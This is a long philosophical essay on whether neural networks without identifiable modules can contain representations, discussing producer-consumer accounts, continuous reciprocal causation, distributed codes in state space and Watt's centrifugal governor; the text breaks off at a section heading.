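# Can neural networks without identifiable modules contain representations?

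## What counts as a module and what counts as a representation

Cognitive scientists explain much of what minds and machines do by supposing that they contain representations, internal states that stand for something else as a map stands for a territory. *Mental Representation*, an encyclopedia entry (Martínez, 2025), describes representations as entities "localized somewhere within" a cognitive system. That location is hard to identify in artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, because the information in a trained network is often spread over many numbers or lasts for only a moment of processing.

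Whether a neural network without identifiable modules can contain representations depends on how strictly "representation" is defined. Some philosophers define a representation as a message passed between modules, which are parts of the system with their own functions. They therefore see no representations where they find no modules. Others use a less demanding definition. The dispute depends on a few terms that different fields use differently.

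### Units, layers and state space

A neural network consists of units, or neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights, and the activations change with every new input.

Most networks arrange their units in layers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network with four input units, two middle layers of four units each and one output unit. In the first middle layer, one unit computes the first input minus the second, its neighbour computes the second minus the first, and both replace any negative result with zero. Inputs of 1 and 0 therefore give activations of 1 and 0, inputs of 0 and 1 give 0 and 1, and equal inputs give 0 and 0. An observer can tell whether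 the two inputs match by looking at both units, but not by looking at the first alone, which outputs 0 both when the inputs are equal and when the second is larger.

That network is feedforward, meaning that signals run only from input to output. In a recurrent network, some connections form loops, so a unit's activation at one step can affect the same unit later. Geiger and colleagues note that one can sometimes "unravel" a loop by treating a unit at step one and the same unit at step two as separate variables.

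The activations of a group of units define a point in the group's state space, which has one dimension for each unit. Two units give a point on a plane, and a thousand units give a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, and a subspace is a set of such combinations. Machine-learning researchers look for representations at several scales. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the single neuron, the layer and the network's entire activation space.

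### A code spread over two neurons

Suppose that two neurons carry two variables, *a* and *b*, by the rule

n1 = (a + b)/√2 and n2 = (a − b)/√2.

| a | b | n1 | n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.24 | 2.83 |

Neither neuron alone holds *a*. The first outputs 2.83 both when *a* is 3 and when *a* is 2. But the combination (n1 + n2)/√2 returns exactly 3 in the top row, 2 in the middle row and 5 in the bottom row, and (n1 − n2)/√2 likewise returns *b*. "Distributed" here means that many units carry each variable and each unit helps to carry several.

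In such a code, one variable can be changed without affecting the other by moving activity along that variable's direction, but not by changing a single neuron. Adding 1.41 to both neurons moves the network from the top row to the bottom row, which raises *a* by 2 and leaves *b* alone. If the second neuron is silenced in the top row, the two formulas return 2 and 2, and both variables come out wrong.

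The Linear Representation Hypothesis is the general form of this code. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets out one framing of it, in which each concept has its own vector (a list of numbers, one per unit) and a network's state is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts it currently captures. The two-neuron code is such a sum, with the vector (1/√2, 1/√2) multiplied by the value of *a* and (1/√2, −1/√2) multiplied by the value of *b*. This example is simpler than most real cases, because two freely varying variables can be recovered exactly from two neurons. If a third such variable were added, no linear formula could recover all three without error.

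The first neuron holds the sum of *a* and *b*, up to a constant factor, and the second holds their difference. A researcher looking for sums and differences would therefore report two single-purpose neurons. The activations alone don't show that *a* and *b* are the right pair of variables. Choosing between the two descriptions requires more information, such as what later parts of the network do with the numbers.

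### Vehicles, contents and what representing takes

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the state that represents something, from the content, which is what it represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is a pattern of lines and the content is the territory. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends this distinction to interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, because they use their favourite word, "feature", for both. The same technical papers use it for a curve detector inside the network and for the curve in the picture.

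Separating content from vehicles gives two research questions. The first is about content, such as whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second is about vehicles, such as whether the classifier does so with a single neuron or a direction, and in which layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds the problem of what grounds content, or what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. It also points out that philosophers were debating how to identify vehicles in neural networks well before the Linear Representation Hypothesis had its name. The lack of identifiable modules is primarily a problem about vehicles. But it is also a problem about content if content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses a state, because we then need some account of which part is the state and which is the rest.

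In everyday machine learning, a representation is a transformed version of the input that captures information useful for a later task, as *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* puts it. By that standard, practically every working layer produces one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) defends this operational usage as good engineering, but warns that anyone who moves from it to the philosophical usage must explain what the representational relation consists in and how a state gets its content. The question about modules matters only for the philosophical usage.

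*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as a representation if it meets a widely used set of three conditions: the pattern carries information about something, the system uses the pattern for that information, and the pattern can misrepresent what it is about.

The two-neuron code illustrates all of them. Let *a* be the distance to a wall, as a robot's sensor reports it. The combination (n1 + n2)/√2 carries information about the distance because it rises and falls with the distance. A later unit uses the combination if it computes it and brakes the robot when the result gets small. The combination can also be wrong, because in fog the sensor may report 3 metres when the wall is 5 metres away, which makes the robot brake too early. The example doesn't require a neuron devoted to distance, but it does assume a later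 unit that uses the combination, and a critic can fairly ask why that unit should count as a separate part.

### One place, one job, separate change

Here, a module is a part of a system that does its own job and interacts with the rest through limited channels. People have long expected complex systems to have modules. Béna (2026), in *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, retells Herbert Simon's watchmaker argument that a system can become very complicated only if it has stable sub-assemblies, so that it doesn't have to start from scratch after every disturbance. Béna also complains that the definition of modularity varies from field to field. Much of this variation comes from treating three properties as one.

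Modules are associated with three properties: they sit in one place, do one job, and can be changed without disturbing other parts. Early brain science gave some reason to expect these properties to occur together. In 1861, Paul Broca had a patient with frontal lobe damage who could pronounce only one syllable but still understood language. Carl Wernicke soon afterwards linked damage in the left temporal lobe to poor comprehension with preserved speech. Each ability seemed to have its own location, and each could fail while the other survived. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and long took it as a clear sign of specialised parts, although Béna notes that critics have since questioned how much it reveals about causes. Karl Lashley, writing around 1930, argued against localisation, holding that areas of cortex could largely substitute for one another.

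Jerry Fodor's 1983 account of mental modules combines nine features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists. They include domain specificity (roughly, one job), fixed neural architecture (roughly, one place), characteristic patterns of breakdown, and informational encapsulation, which restricts what a module can draw on from elsewhere in the mind. Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree, so a module need not have a fixed place in the brain.

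Something can have some of these properties without the others. A file on an old hard disk may be stored in scattered fragments, but it has one purpose and can be edited without changing the files around it. A heart is in one place and has one main job, but stopping it soon affects the lungs. Zerilli's *Neuroplasticity, neural reuse, and the language module* discusses neural reuse, in which one localized brain region takes part in several different functions.

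The distinction that matters most for artificial networks is between locality and modularity. In *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, a short commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Bischof (1997) objected that others in the same exchange had often used the two terms interchangeably. Bischof separated the two and argued for a "weak" modularity. Béna's experiments give the distinction some empirical support. Networks whose wiring Béna had divided into modules developed functionally specialised parts only when resources were limited in particular ways and the task itself divided into separable parts.

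Many people would name layers first if asked for the parts of a network, and Harvey (1992), in *Untimed and Misrepresented*, allows that a module could be a layer or a group of nodes within one. But Harvey also observes that layers usually fail a natural test for a good boundary, which is that a section should have many connections inside it and few to the outside. In a standard feedforward network, the units of a layer have no connections to each other, while each may connect to every unit of the next layer.

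### The locatability condition

The definition of a module above mentions a job and limited channels but not a place. The "locatability condition" adds that a module must be bounded in space, so that we can say which part of the network it is, or in time, so that we can say when during processing it exists. The name is a descriptive label with no established source in the literature.

Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, ranks notions of representation by how much they require. On the most minimal notion, a creature has mental representations as long as it is true to say that it believes or perceives something. On Ryder's "thin" notion, an identifiable state inside the creature must make that statement true. Ryder illustrates the difference with a dog that gets excited and fetches its leash whenever its owner says "Walkies!". On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, the dog believes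 that a walk is coming if its behaviour fits that pattern. In principle, a different internal condition could produce the behaviour each time. The dog would still have the belief, but no repeatable state would correspond to it, so on the thin notion there would be no representation.

Ryder's thin notion requires a locatable representation, while the locatability condition requires a locatable module. These requirements are related because many accounts hold that a state represents something only through what another part does with it. If that other part has no boundaries, such accounts can't be applied.

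How strict the spatial form is depends on what counts as a part. The whole network is always a bounded region, so the condition must require a smaller part to rule anything out. If parts must be sets of units, the two-neuron code doesn't meet the condition for *a*, because the only set that carries *a* also carries *b*. If a direction in state space counts as a part, the same code easily meets it. Much of the disagreement about distributed networks is about this choice. Calling a direction a "place" needs justification, since a direction has no physical border. But one can measure a direction and change it while leaving the rest alone, which is most of what people wanted from places.

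In a recurrent network, a state can have a definite location at each step without staying in one place, so it matters whether we look for its location at each step or over the whole run. Suppose two units swap activations at every step, starting with 3 in the first and 0 in the second. The 3 is in the first unit at step one and the second at step two. Neither unit holds the 3 throughout, and both average 1.5 over time, but at any given step we can say exactly which unit holds it.

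Signal delays can make it hard to identify even a network's state. Harvey points out that network models usually give every connection a delay of exactly one step, or else update one randomly chosen node at a time, and he regards such clocked networks as a special and rather artificial subset of what is possible. When delays differ between connections, the activations at one instant leave out the signals still in transit. Identifying a state may then require looking at a stretch of time, and it may not be obvious where that stretch begins or ends.

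### What "no identifiable modules" can mean

Someone who says a network has no identifiable modules could be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The boldest claim is that the network has no modules under any description. Whether this is true depends on which descriptions are allowed. If there is no restriction, it is hard to see how the claim could be true of any network of interest, since a sufficiently contrived description can group almost anything with anything. Geiger and colleagues also warn that the looser the rules for matching a system to an algorithm, the more claims about representation come out true, perhaps far too many. With a sensible restriction, the claim becomes a serious one. If it holds for some network, then either that network has no representations or representations don't need modules.

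A different claim is that the network can be divided in many ways, with little reason to prefer one over another. Harvey thinks this is usually so, and since he requires a representation to have a producer and a user, he concludes that internal representations exist only relative to a division that some observer has chosen. Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a circuit with four binary inputs. One description has a variable for whether the first two inputs match, another for whether the last two match, and an output that compares the two variables. An alternative keeps the first variable but replaces the second with one that computes the final output directly from all four inputs. Each description can be translated into the other without loss, but only the first has a variable that depends on just the last two inputs.

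The two descriptions differ in which changes they treat as simple. Flipping only the shared variable in the alternative description flips two variables in the original. If there is an independent reason to regard certain changes to the network as basic, for instance because they correspond to what its physical parts can do, that may favor one description over the other. If there is no such reason, we can still say that the network represents something, either only relative to a description, as Harvey holds, or under each description.

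The weakest claim is that the methods used so far have found no modules. A search can directly establish only this much, and the two-neuron code shows that this may be poor evidence that modules are absent. A researcher who tested its neurons one at a time for *a* would find that both respond to a mixture and might report that the network has no part for *a*, but a search over directions would find one immediately. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) calls a neuron modular when it encodes a single variable. The paper notes that biological and artificial neurons sometimes do this and sometimes mix several variables, and it derives conditions on the data that determine which occurs in a simple class of networks. A network with mixed neurons may have modules at the level of directions, or it may have none at all. Even if representations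 need modules, a failed search therefore leaves open whether the network contains representations until someone has tried other tests for modularity.

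## The argument that a representation needs a producer and a user

The argument that representations need modules starts from ordinary symbols. Harvey holds that a symbol represents something only when a person Q uses the symbol P to represent an object R to a person S. Q and S have to share a convention, because the link between P and R is arbitrary. Many Europeans and Americans call someone over by curling a raised forefinger, while the Turkish gesture is to flap a flat hand downward. Neither movement means "come here" by itself, so anyone who says what a gesture means should be ready to say who makes it and for whom.

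Harvey then turns to computer programs. A programmer may use the variable *pop_size* to represent the size of a population to herself and to anyone who reads the code. For a counter that matters only inside the program, programmers tend to imagine little agents, some keeping count and others consulting the count. The program's listing makes clear what each of these agents is supposed to do. A trained network has no such listing, and Harvey's argument about it runs roughly as follows:

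1. A thing represents only when some Q uses it to represent something to some S.
2. There are no people inside a network, so parts of the network must fill the places of Q and S. These parts are modules, and the representation is what passes between them.
3. A trained network is a collection of units, connections, weights and update rules. An observer can usually divide it into modules in many ways, with little to choose between them.
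4. An observer must therefore choose a division before anything in the network counts as Q or S.
5. To claim that a network contains internal representations is therefore to propose such a division, in shorthand.

The first premise is the most doubtful. The 2025 paper *Is there a future for AI without representation?* compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing temperature, and the paper raises the question of whether it does so in its own right or only for someone who reads it. A thermometer gets its function from the people who make and read it. A network's internal states have no such readers, so Harvey's formula applies to them only if a module can act as the reader without understanding anything.

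Representations could depend on how a network is divided, as Harvey claims, without being anyone's invention. The small network that Geiger and colleagues describe has two units that together show whether the first two inputs match. If an observer draws a boundary around both units, the activations that leave it carry that information. If the boundary encloses only the first unit, the activations that leave it show whether the first input is larger. Both descriptions are true at once. The observer chooses the boundary but not the information that crosses it, much as a physicist can choose a frame of reference but not a train's speed in that frame.

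### Why layers can pass for modules

When connectionists (researchers who model the mind with neural networks) speak of a distributed representation, Harvey thinks they usually mean whatever one layer passes to the next. The two layers then serve as Q and S, even though layers fail his test, which requires dense connections inside and few outside.

Suppose a network has ten layers of 100 units, and each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. If the observer treats each layer as a module, all 90,000 connections run between modules. The network does better on the test if the observer divides it into two modules with a single cut between layers, because 80,000 connections then lie inside the modules and only 10,000 run between them. But these totals are the same wherever the cut falls, so the test gives no reason to cut after the third layer instead of the seventh.

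Layers can still act as sender and receiver because of the order of processing. In a plain feedforward network, earlier units can affect the output only through the next layer, so that layer's activations include everything the later units receive from them. This depends on signals travelling in one direction. Harvey points out that in the primate visual system, many more fibres run to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex, from the cortex than from the retina. With so many signals travelling in both directions, each side is a sender and a receiver at the same time, and unequal signal delays make the roles even harder to separate.

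### Idle in some networks, cheap in all

Some systems may not divide into modules in any helpful way. Harvey uses a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1977 between two types of theory in artificial intelligence. A Type 1 theory splits a problem into smaller problems and gives an algorithm for solving them. A Type 2 theory is for problems that can be solved only by many processes acting at once, whose interaction is its own simplest description. An observer can still divide a Type 2 system into modules, but the divisions would be arbitrary, and Harvey expects talk of representation to be of little use there. He considers it an empirical question whether a given problem has a Type 1 theory.

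Harvey illustrates this with the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Its proof took thousands of hours of computing, and nobody can take it in as a whole. He suggests that parts of the brain could be at least as complex. The illustration isn't ideal, because Harvey needs an example of something whose parts have no separate jobs. The proof is too large to survey, but it consists of many special cases that a computer can check separately.

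If no way of dividing a network into modules helps explain it, then calling the signals between its parts representations doesn't help either, though it isn't false. Harvey accepts that an observer can divide any network into modules somehow, and that representations then mediate between them. An unwelcome consequence is that a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would have representations just as a trained one does. A later proof raises a similar worry by showing that any algorithm fits any network if the rules for matching them are loose enough.

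Representations are so easy to find here because dividing a network in two supplies a Q, an S and a P (the activations that cross the cut) but doesn't settle R, what P represents. Harvey says elsewhere that anyone who talks of representation should be able to suggest how the convention behind it arose. A random network fails this requirement, because nothing in its history has tied its activations to anything in particular. A trained network may meet it, since training adjusts both sides of the cut until the later side can use the activations it receives from the earlier side. Harvey would have had a more selective notion of representation if he had applied this requirement to networks.

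### Consumers and the job of representing

Some philosophers have tried to derive R from a system's history. On teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan pioneered in 1984, an internal state means *cat* if and only if its natural function is to indicate cats. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that some of these theories, such as Karen Neander's, stress the producer of a representation, while Millikan's stresses the consumer. Producer and consumer correspond to Harvey's Q and S, but Millikan's consumer is a mechanism that has its own function whether or not an observer picks it out.

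Even so, a producer and a consumer may not be enough to determine what a state represents. A frog's tongue lashes out when a certain internal state occurs. Egan (2018) reports in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that different philosophers have taken this state to represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Choosing *fly* emphasises the state's normal causes, and so its production, while choosing *frog food* emphasises its effects on the frog's nutrition, and so its consumption.

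Artificial networks raise a further difficulty for this approach, because training usually adjusts all the weights together to improve a single score. That history gives the whole network a task, but it doesn't identify one part as the producer and another as the consumer.

William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) also raises the question of what using a representation involves, under the name "job description challenge". A theory that posits representations must explain, in physical or computational terms, what a state does that makes it a representation. Ramsey compares a theorist who can't explain this to a biologist who claims to have found a pump in some organic process but can say only that it absorbs a chemical, which would make it a sponge. He also distinguishes a state's job as a representation from its content, or what it is about. A compass needle is about magnetic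 north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because someone consults it.

Ramsey quotes Dennett on a dilemma. A representation needs a user who can understand it, so psychology seems to require a little person inside the head. But there is no such person, and positing one would leave that person's own understanding to be explained. Dennett proposes explaining the clever interpreter in terms of less clever components, and those in terms of still simpler ones, until no component needs to understand anything.

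Ramsey thinks a theory can fail his challenge in two ways. It can leave the user unexplained, which is his complaint about Millikan on one reading of her work (he allows that there are others). Or it can explain so much away that only a causal relay remains, a state that passes an effect along and does nothing recognisably representational. He believes traditional computer models of the mind meet the challenge, because some of their internal structures work like maps, and that most newer models, including connectionist networks, don't. If he is right, finding modules wouldn't be enough to rescue Harvey's account, because a layer that passes numbers to the next layer has a clear sender and receiver but may still be a relay.

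But Ramsey's own standard relies on intuition. Egan describes one of Ramsey's examples, a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because a rudder follows a groove of the same shape. Ramsey counts the groove as a representation. The psychologist François Tonneau objected that, by this standard, a key represents a lock.

### Regions of state space

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that meaning can't always come from an interpreter. The word "cat" may be about cats because it makes people think about cats, but explaining the meaning of those thoughts in the same way would start a regress. Shea argues that content depends instead on how a state arises in response to input, how it interacts with other representations, and what behaviour results. In one version of Shea's theory, as Harding summarises it, a component represents something if it carries correlational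 information that helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

According to Geiger and colleagues, Shea suggested in 2007 that vehicles could be something like sets of points in the state space of a group of neurons, so they need not be neurons or groups of neurons. The two-neuron robot from the previous section shows how this might work. The distance to the wall is (n1 + n2)/√2, so the wall is less than 1 metre away when n1 + n2 is below 1.41. On a plane with one axis for each neuron, the states that meet this condition fill the area on one side of a straight line. If the robot brakes whenever its state falls in that area, the area is a plausible vehicle for "the wall is near". The area includes states with many different values of the second variable, *b*, and whether a state falls in it depends on both neurons.

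This removes the need for an interpreter who understands, but something must still respond in the same way to all the points in the area. Otherwise, the area would be only a shape that somebody drew on a graph. In the robot, the brakes respond this way. In a larger network, the response might involve thousands of units that also do other things. As far as this outline goes, Shea's theory doesn't require a boundary around those units, but it does require one around the system that performs the task. Shea also uses "state" loosely enough to include events and processes, which leaves room for vehicles that exist only as changes over time.

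Geiger and colleagues think some vehicles may be more abstract still. In the alternative version of their four-input circuit, the second variable computes the final answer directly. To make this circuit behave as if only the first match had changed, an experimenter has to fix the first variable and replace the rule that governs the second. No set of points in state space corresponds to that change, so they propose to think of the vehicle in terms of the operation that puts the circuit into the right condition, and this operation has no location in the network. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, is similarly permissive, arguing that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle and several formats, and that we shouldn't look for just one.

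### Use by the rest of the system

Harding turns the three conditions for representation into tests for language models. She tests a pattern of activations, meaning the set of activations that a component takes across the inputs of a task, one for each input. She ties the use condition to that task, and her error condition requires only that an activation could in principle misrepresent the property for some input. She offers these as building blocks for different theories and doesn't claim that they define representation.

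In one of her examples, the language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher proposes that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for the network to represent a word's part of speech and to get it wrong. The three tests are meant to specify this, and none of them mentions a second module that receives the message.

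A user does appear in her set-up, though. She treats the system as two functions in sequence, an "encoder" that turns the input into the activation and a "decoder" that turns the activation into the output. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, she suggests taking the activation at one layer and one position in the text, with the layers below as the encoder and the layers above as the decoder. (The split isn't perfectly clean, because later layers also draw on activations at other positions.)

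The encoder and decoder resemble Harvey's Q and S but require less of the network. The decoder is whatever comes after the chosen activation. It doesn't need its own function or limited channels, so it isn't a module in the sense used here. Once a researcher chooses an activation to study, that choice determines what sends and what receives. Harding's tests also address R. A random network carries information about its inputs, but it performs no task well, so there is no success for that information to explain.

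In a recurrent network, the same approach requires dividing the processing by time. The state at one step separates earlier processing from later processing, and the user is the same network at a later step. This satisfies the temporal form of the locatability condition, as long as the network has well-defined steps.

The observer's choices still matter, because the tests depend on a task. Harding notes that researchers may want to explain how a model does things that nobody trained it to do. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. That paper also drops the misrepresentation test, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Dropping the test seems a serious loss. Ramsey argues that if someone announced a technical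 notion of representation that left no room for error, we would conclude that the states weren't representing anything.

Keeping the test also creates a problem. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost implements the same-or-different algorithm, but treats one unequal pair as equal and gives the wrong answer. One could naturally say that the network misrepresents the pair. One could also say that it perfectly implements a slightly different algorithm, which makes an exception for that pair, so there is no error inside it. They suggest two reasons to prefer the first description. It may be simpler, or a larger system may treat the wrong answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. If the second reason is what matters, the account again needs a user, though one outside the network.

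Some philosophers would say that Harding's use test is too weak. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires "content-sensitive downstream use", meaning that later operations respond to what a state is about, not just to its position in a formal space. It is hard to see how any mechanism could do this. Egan cites Fodor's "formality condition", which says that computational processes respond only to the non-semantic properties of representations. If so, a strict reading of the 2026 requirement would rule out representations in ordinary computers as well as in neural networks, even those with identifiable modules.

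### What the notion does for an explanation

Egan stops looking for a relation in nature that fixes content. She separates two mappings, using an adding machine as her example. One picks out the physical states that serve as vehicles, such as those that realise numerals, and the other assigns numbers to those vehicles. The machine adds if the states that stand for *n* and *m* cause the state that stands for *n* + *m*. Egan considers the vehicles as real as genes, but treats everyday contents such as *fly* as part of a "gloss" that scientists add to connect the mechanism with the ability they want to explain. They may choose *fly* to understand the frog's place in its environment, or *small dark moving thing* to understand how its eyes work. The facts still limit the choice, since nobody could justifiably interpret a system's states as stock prices unless those states tracked the market.

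Distributed networks pose no special problem on this account. Egan says that a model posits representations if it treats characteristic patterns of activation across hidden units (those between input and output) as causes of some ability and assigns contents to them. Processes inside the network "read" these patterns only by responding to their form. Only the scientist is concerned with what the patterns mean, so S is the scientist rather than part of the network. Ramsey would object that this leaves only relays inside the network. Egan replies that successful reductions often have this kind of result, as when biochemistry explained life without appealing to a vital force.

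Her position does require that a vehicle be able to have causal powers. An activation pattern spread over many units has effects, so it meets this requirement. It is less clear that an operation can be a vehicle, as Geiger and colleagues propose, because nobody performs the operation in an undisturbed network.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what the notion of representation allows scientists to do, rather than what representation is. Someone who found a computer on a beach would probably describe its circuits in terms of 1s and 0s, because logic is a ready-made model of their causal structure. Researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, describe its gears in terms of the sun and moon for the same reason. Richmond thinks neuroscientists who say that a brain area represents faces are similarly using relationships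 in the environment as a model of what happens in the brain. He admits that this would be hopeless as a theory of what representation is, since one person's hippocampus (a part of the brain involved in navigation) would then represent everyone else's.

Like Egan, Richmond doesn't require a user inside the system. But he thinks representational explanation comes in degrees, and parts become important again for the stronger explanations. An explanation is very weak when scientists describe only a system's inputs and outputs in terms of the environment. It is thorough when they can also describe the steps in between, as in a simplified account of vision that goes from edges to shapes to objects to a face. A network whose intermediate steps nobody could identify would allow only the weak kind, which is close to what Harvey says about Type 2 systems. The steps don't have to be modules, however.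 A state that involves every unit in a layer would count as a step if researchers could establish what it corresponds to.

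## The argument that entangled causes rule out representations

Richmond's account of explanation doesn't require modules, but the philosopher Michael Wheeler thinks representation does. He also thinks enough feedback among a system's parts can leave the system without modules. While Harvey's difficulty was that an observer can divide a network in too many ways, Wheeler's is that the causal interactions within the network may not support any useful division.

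### Why feedback threatens modules

"On-line" intelligence means adjusting behaviour fluidly to what the senses report, as people do when they play squash. Wheeler (2001), in *Two threats to representation*, considers two reasons to doubt that representations in the brain explain such behaviour. One is that the body and the environment may produce much of the flexibility that people credit to the brain. A springy leg, for instance, helps a runner cope with rough ground without representing it. Wheeler responds that a representational system must not only contribute to flexible behaviour but also have two architectural traits, which he calls arbitrariness and homuncularity.

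Arbitrariness means, roughly, that an element does its job because of the information it carries, so a physically different element with the same information could replace it. A red light and a raised flag can both signal a driver to stop. The leg doesn't meet this condition because it does its job by being springy.

In *Minimal Representing*, Wheeler (2008) calls a system homuncular when it divides into a hierarchy of communicating modules, each with a well-defined sub-task that contributes to the overall solution. The word comes from "homunculus", or little person, but the modules needn't understand anything. One of Wheeler's examples of a system with representations is Toto, a mobile robot that navigates by sonar. If Toto keeps detecting nearby objects on its right while its compass bearing stays the same, it records a "right wall". It stores such records as connected nodes in a graph,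 which it later uses to find its way. Recording landmarks and planning routes are different sub-tasks, and the second uses the landmarks stored by the first.

Wheeler's other reason for doubt is what the philosopher Andy Clark calls continuous reciprocal causation, in which many parts of a system interact at once through feedback loops. Each part's contribution partly determines and partly depends on those of many others, and these contributions may change radically over time. Wheeler argues that as such causation increases, it becomes harder to find parts that one can reliably identify again and that have distinct, robust roles. Each sub-task depends on more parts, whose contributions vary with the context. The system then has no modules, so it isn't homuncular, and since Wheeler considers homuncularity necessary for representation, it has no representations either.

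The last step is the easiest to dispute. Harding's tests don't require the user of a representation to be a module, so someone who accepts them can agree with everything Wheeler says about modules and still find representations in an entangled system.

### From a bet to a stern test

Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, admitted to sympathy with the "dynamical rebels", who described cognition as the changing state of a system over time rather than as computation with representations. By 2001 he had accepted a role for representations, though not a secure one. His paper of that year ends by discussing an "empirical bet" that biological nervous systems don't exhibit the kind of causation that threatens that role.

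Wheeler soon became more cautious about the bet. In the abstract of a talk, *Friends Reunited?*, Wheeler (2002) wrote that it was much less clear than one might naively imagine whether nervous systems contain "dangerous levels" of continuous reciprocal causation. He credited this lesson to evolutionary robotics, in which researchers use simulated selection to design robot controllers. In an article with the same main title, Wheeler (2005) argued that the threat from the body and environment can be resisted, but that continuous reciprocal causation is "a stern test for our representational intuitions".

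Wheeler didn't conclude that brains fail the test. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argued that the mechanisms behind real-time action work by continuous reciprocal causation and therefore contain no representations. Wheeler accepts that this may be true of some actions but sees no compelling reason to think it true of all. He doubts, for instance, that feedback alone could explain how an agent responds to what is relevant in its situation. He prefers a view in which continuous reciprocal causation governs the switches between special-purpose routines, some of which have modules and representations.

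If that picture is right, a system could have a module while it runs one routine and lose it when it switches to another. Such a module would meet the temporal form of the locatability condition, although Wheeler doesn't put it that way.

### The centrifugal governor

The best-known example of mutual causation in this debate is a device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a constant speed. A spindle turns with the engine's flywheel. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends rise as the spindle speeds up and fall as it slows down. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms reduce the steam and slow the engine, while falling arms let in more.

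In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defends the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis. In earlier papers he had used Watt's governor to show how a device could control something without representing it. For contrast, he imagined a computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates a new valve setting, adjusts the valve and starts again. It has a separate component for each task, and the components pass representations to each other. Watt's governor has no such cycle, because its arms and valve move together all the time.

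Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, and Bechtel answers each in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. One reason was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations still depend on the idea. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve mechanism could use.

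Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but says that representation also requires a user, and that the valve is one. Van Gelder further denied that the two were even properly correlated, since the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel thinks this means only that the angle partly misrepresents the speed during the lag, and that an account of representation should allow for misrepresentation.

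The lag can be worked out from the standard equation for the arms, which goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell:

θ″ = n²ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, θ″ is the angle's acceleration, and ω is the engine speed. The constants are n for the gearing, g for gravity, l for the length of the arms and r for friction. If n is 1, g/l is 10 and the arms are steady at 60 degrees, the equation gives an engine speed of 4.47 radians per second. If the speed suddenly jumps to 5.48, the arms are still at 60 degrees at that instant, so the angle alone still gives 4.47. But the arms have started to accelerate at 4.33 radians per second squared, and the angle and acceleration together give 5.48.

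The arms' motion therefore carries accurate information about the speed even when their angle doesn't. But the valve's setting depends only on the angle. If a representation is a state that the system uses for the information it carries, the angle is a better candidate than the motion, and it misrepresents the speed for as long as the lag lasts. This argument goes slightly beyond Bechtel's reply, which doesn't treat the motion as a separate candidate.

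Van Gelder's deepest objection was that angle and speed continually determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing can't stand in for something it also affects, and this seems right. Drivers adjust their speed in response to the speedometer, but the needle still shows how fast the car is going.

Bechtel also argues that the governor has three modules, which work on different physical principles. Steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. Engineers can describe one part of the loop on its own. The equation above, for example, treats the engine's speed as given, although in the working machine the speed depends on the arms. *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* (2022) argues that philosophers have neglected such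 modelling choices when they assess what we can learn about cognition from dynamical models.

The governor is therefore a weak test of Wheeler's argument. It has feedback, but few parts, and each part always does the same job.

Bechtel's replies don't settle whether the arms represent anything. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, thinks that Bechtel and van Gelder probably disagreed because they had different conceptions of representation. He also reports Ramsey's counterexample to undemanding conceptions. The firing pin of a gun reliably passes on the effect of pulling the trigger, and designers include it for that purpose, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Perhaps the governor's arms are only a relay too. If so, feedback isn't the reason they fail to represent, since a firing pin involves no feedback.

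### Sixteen propositions in one small network

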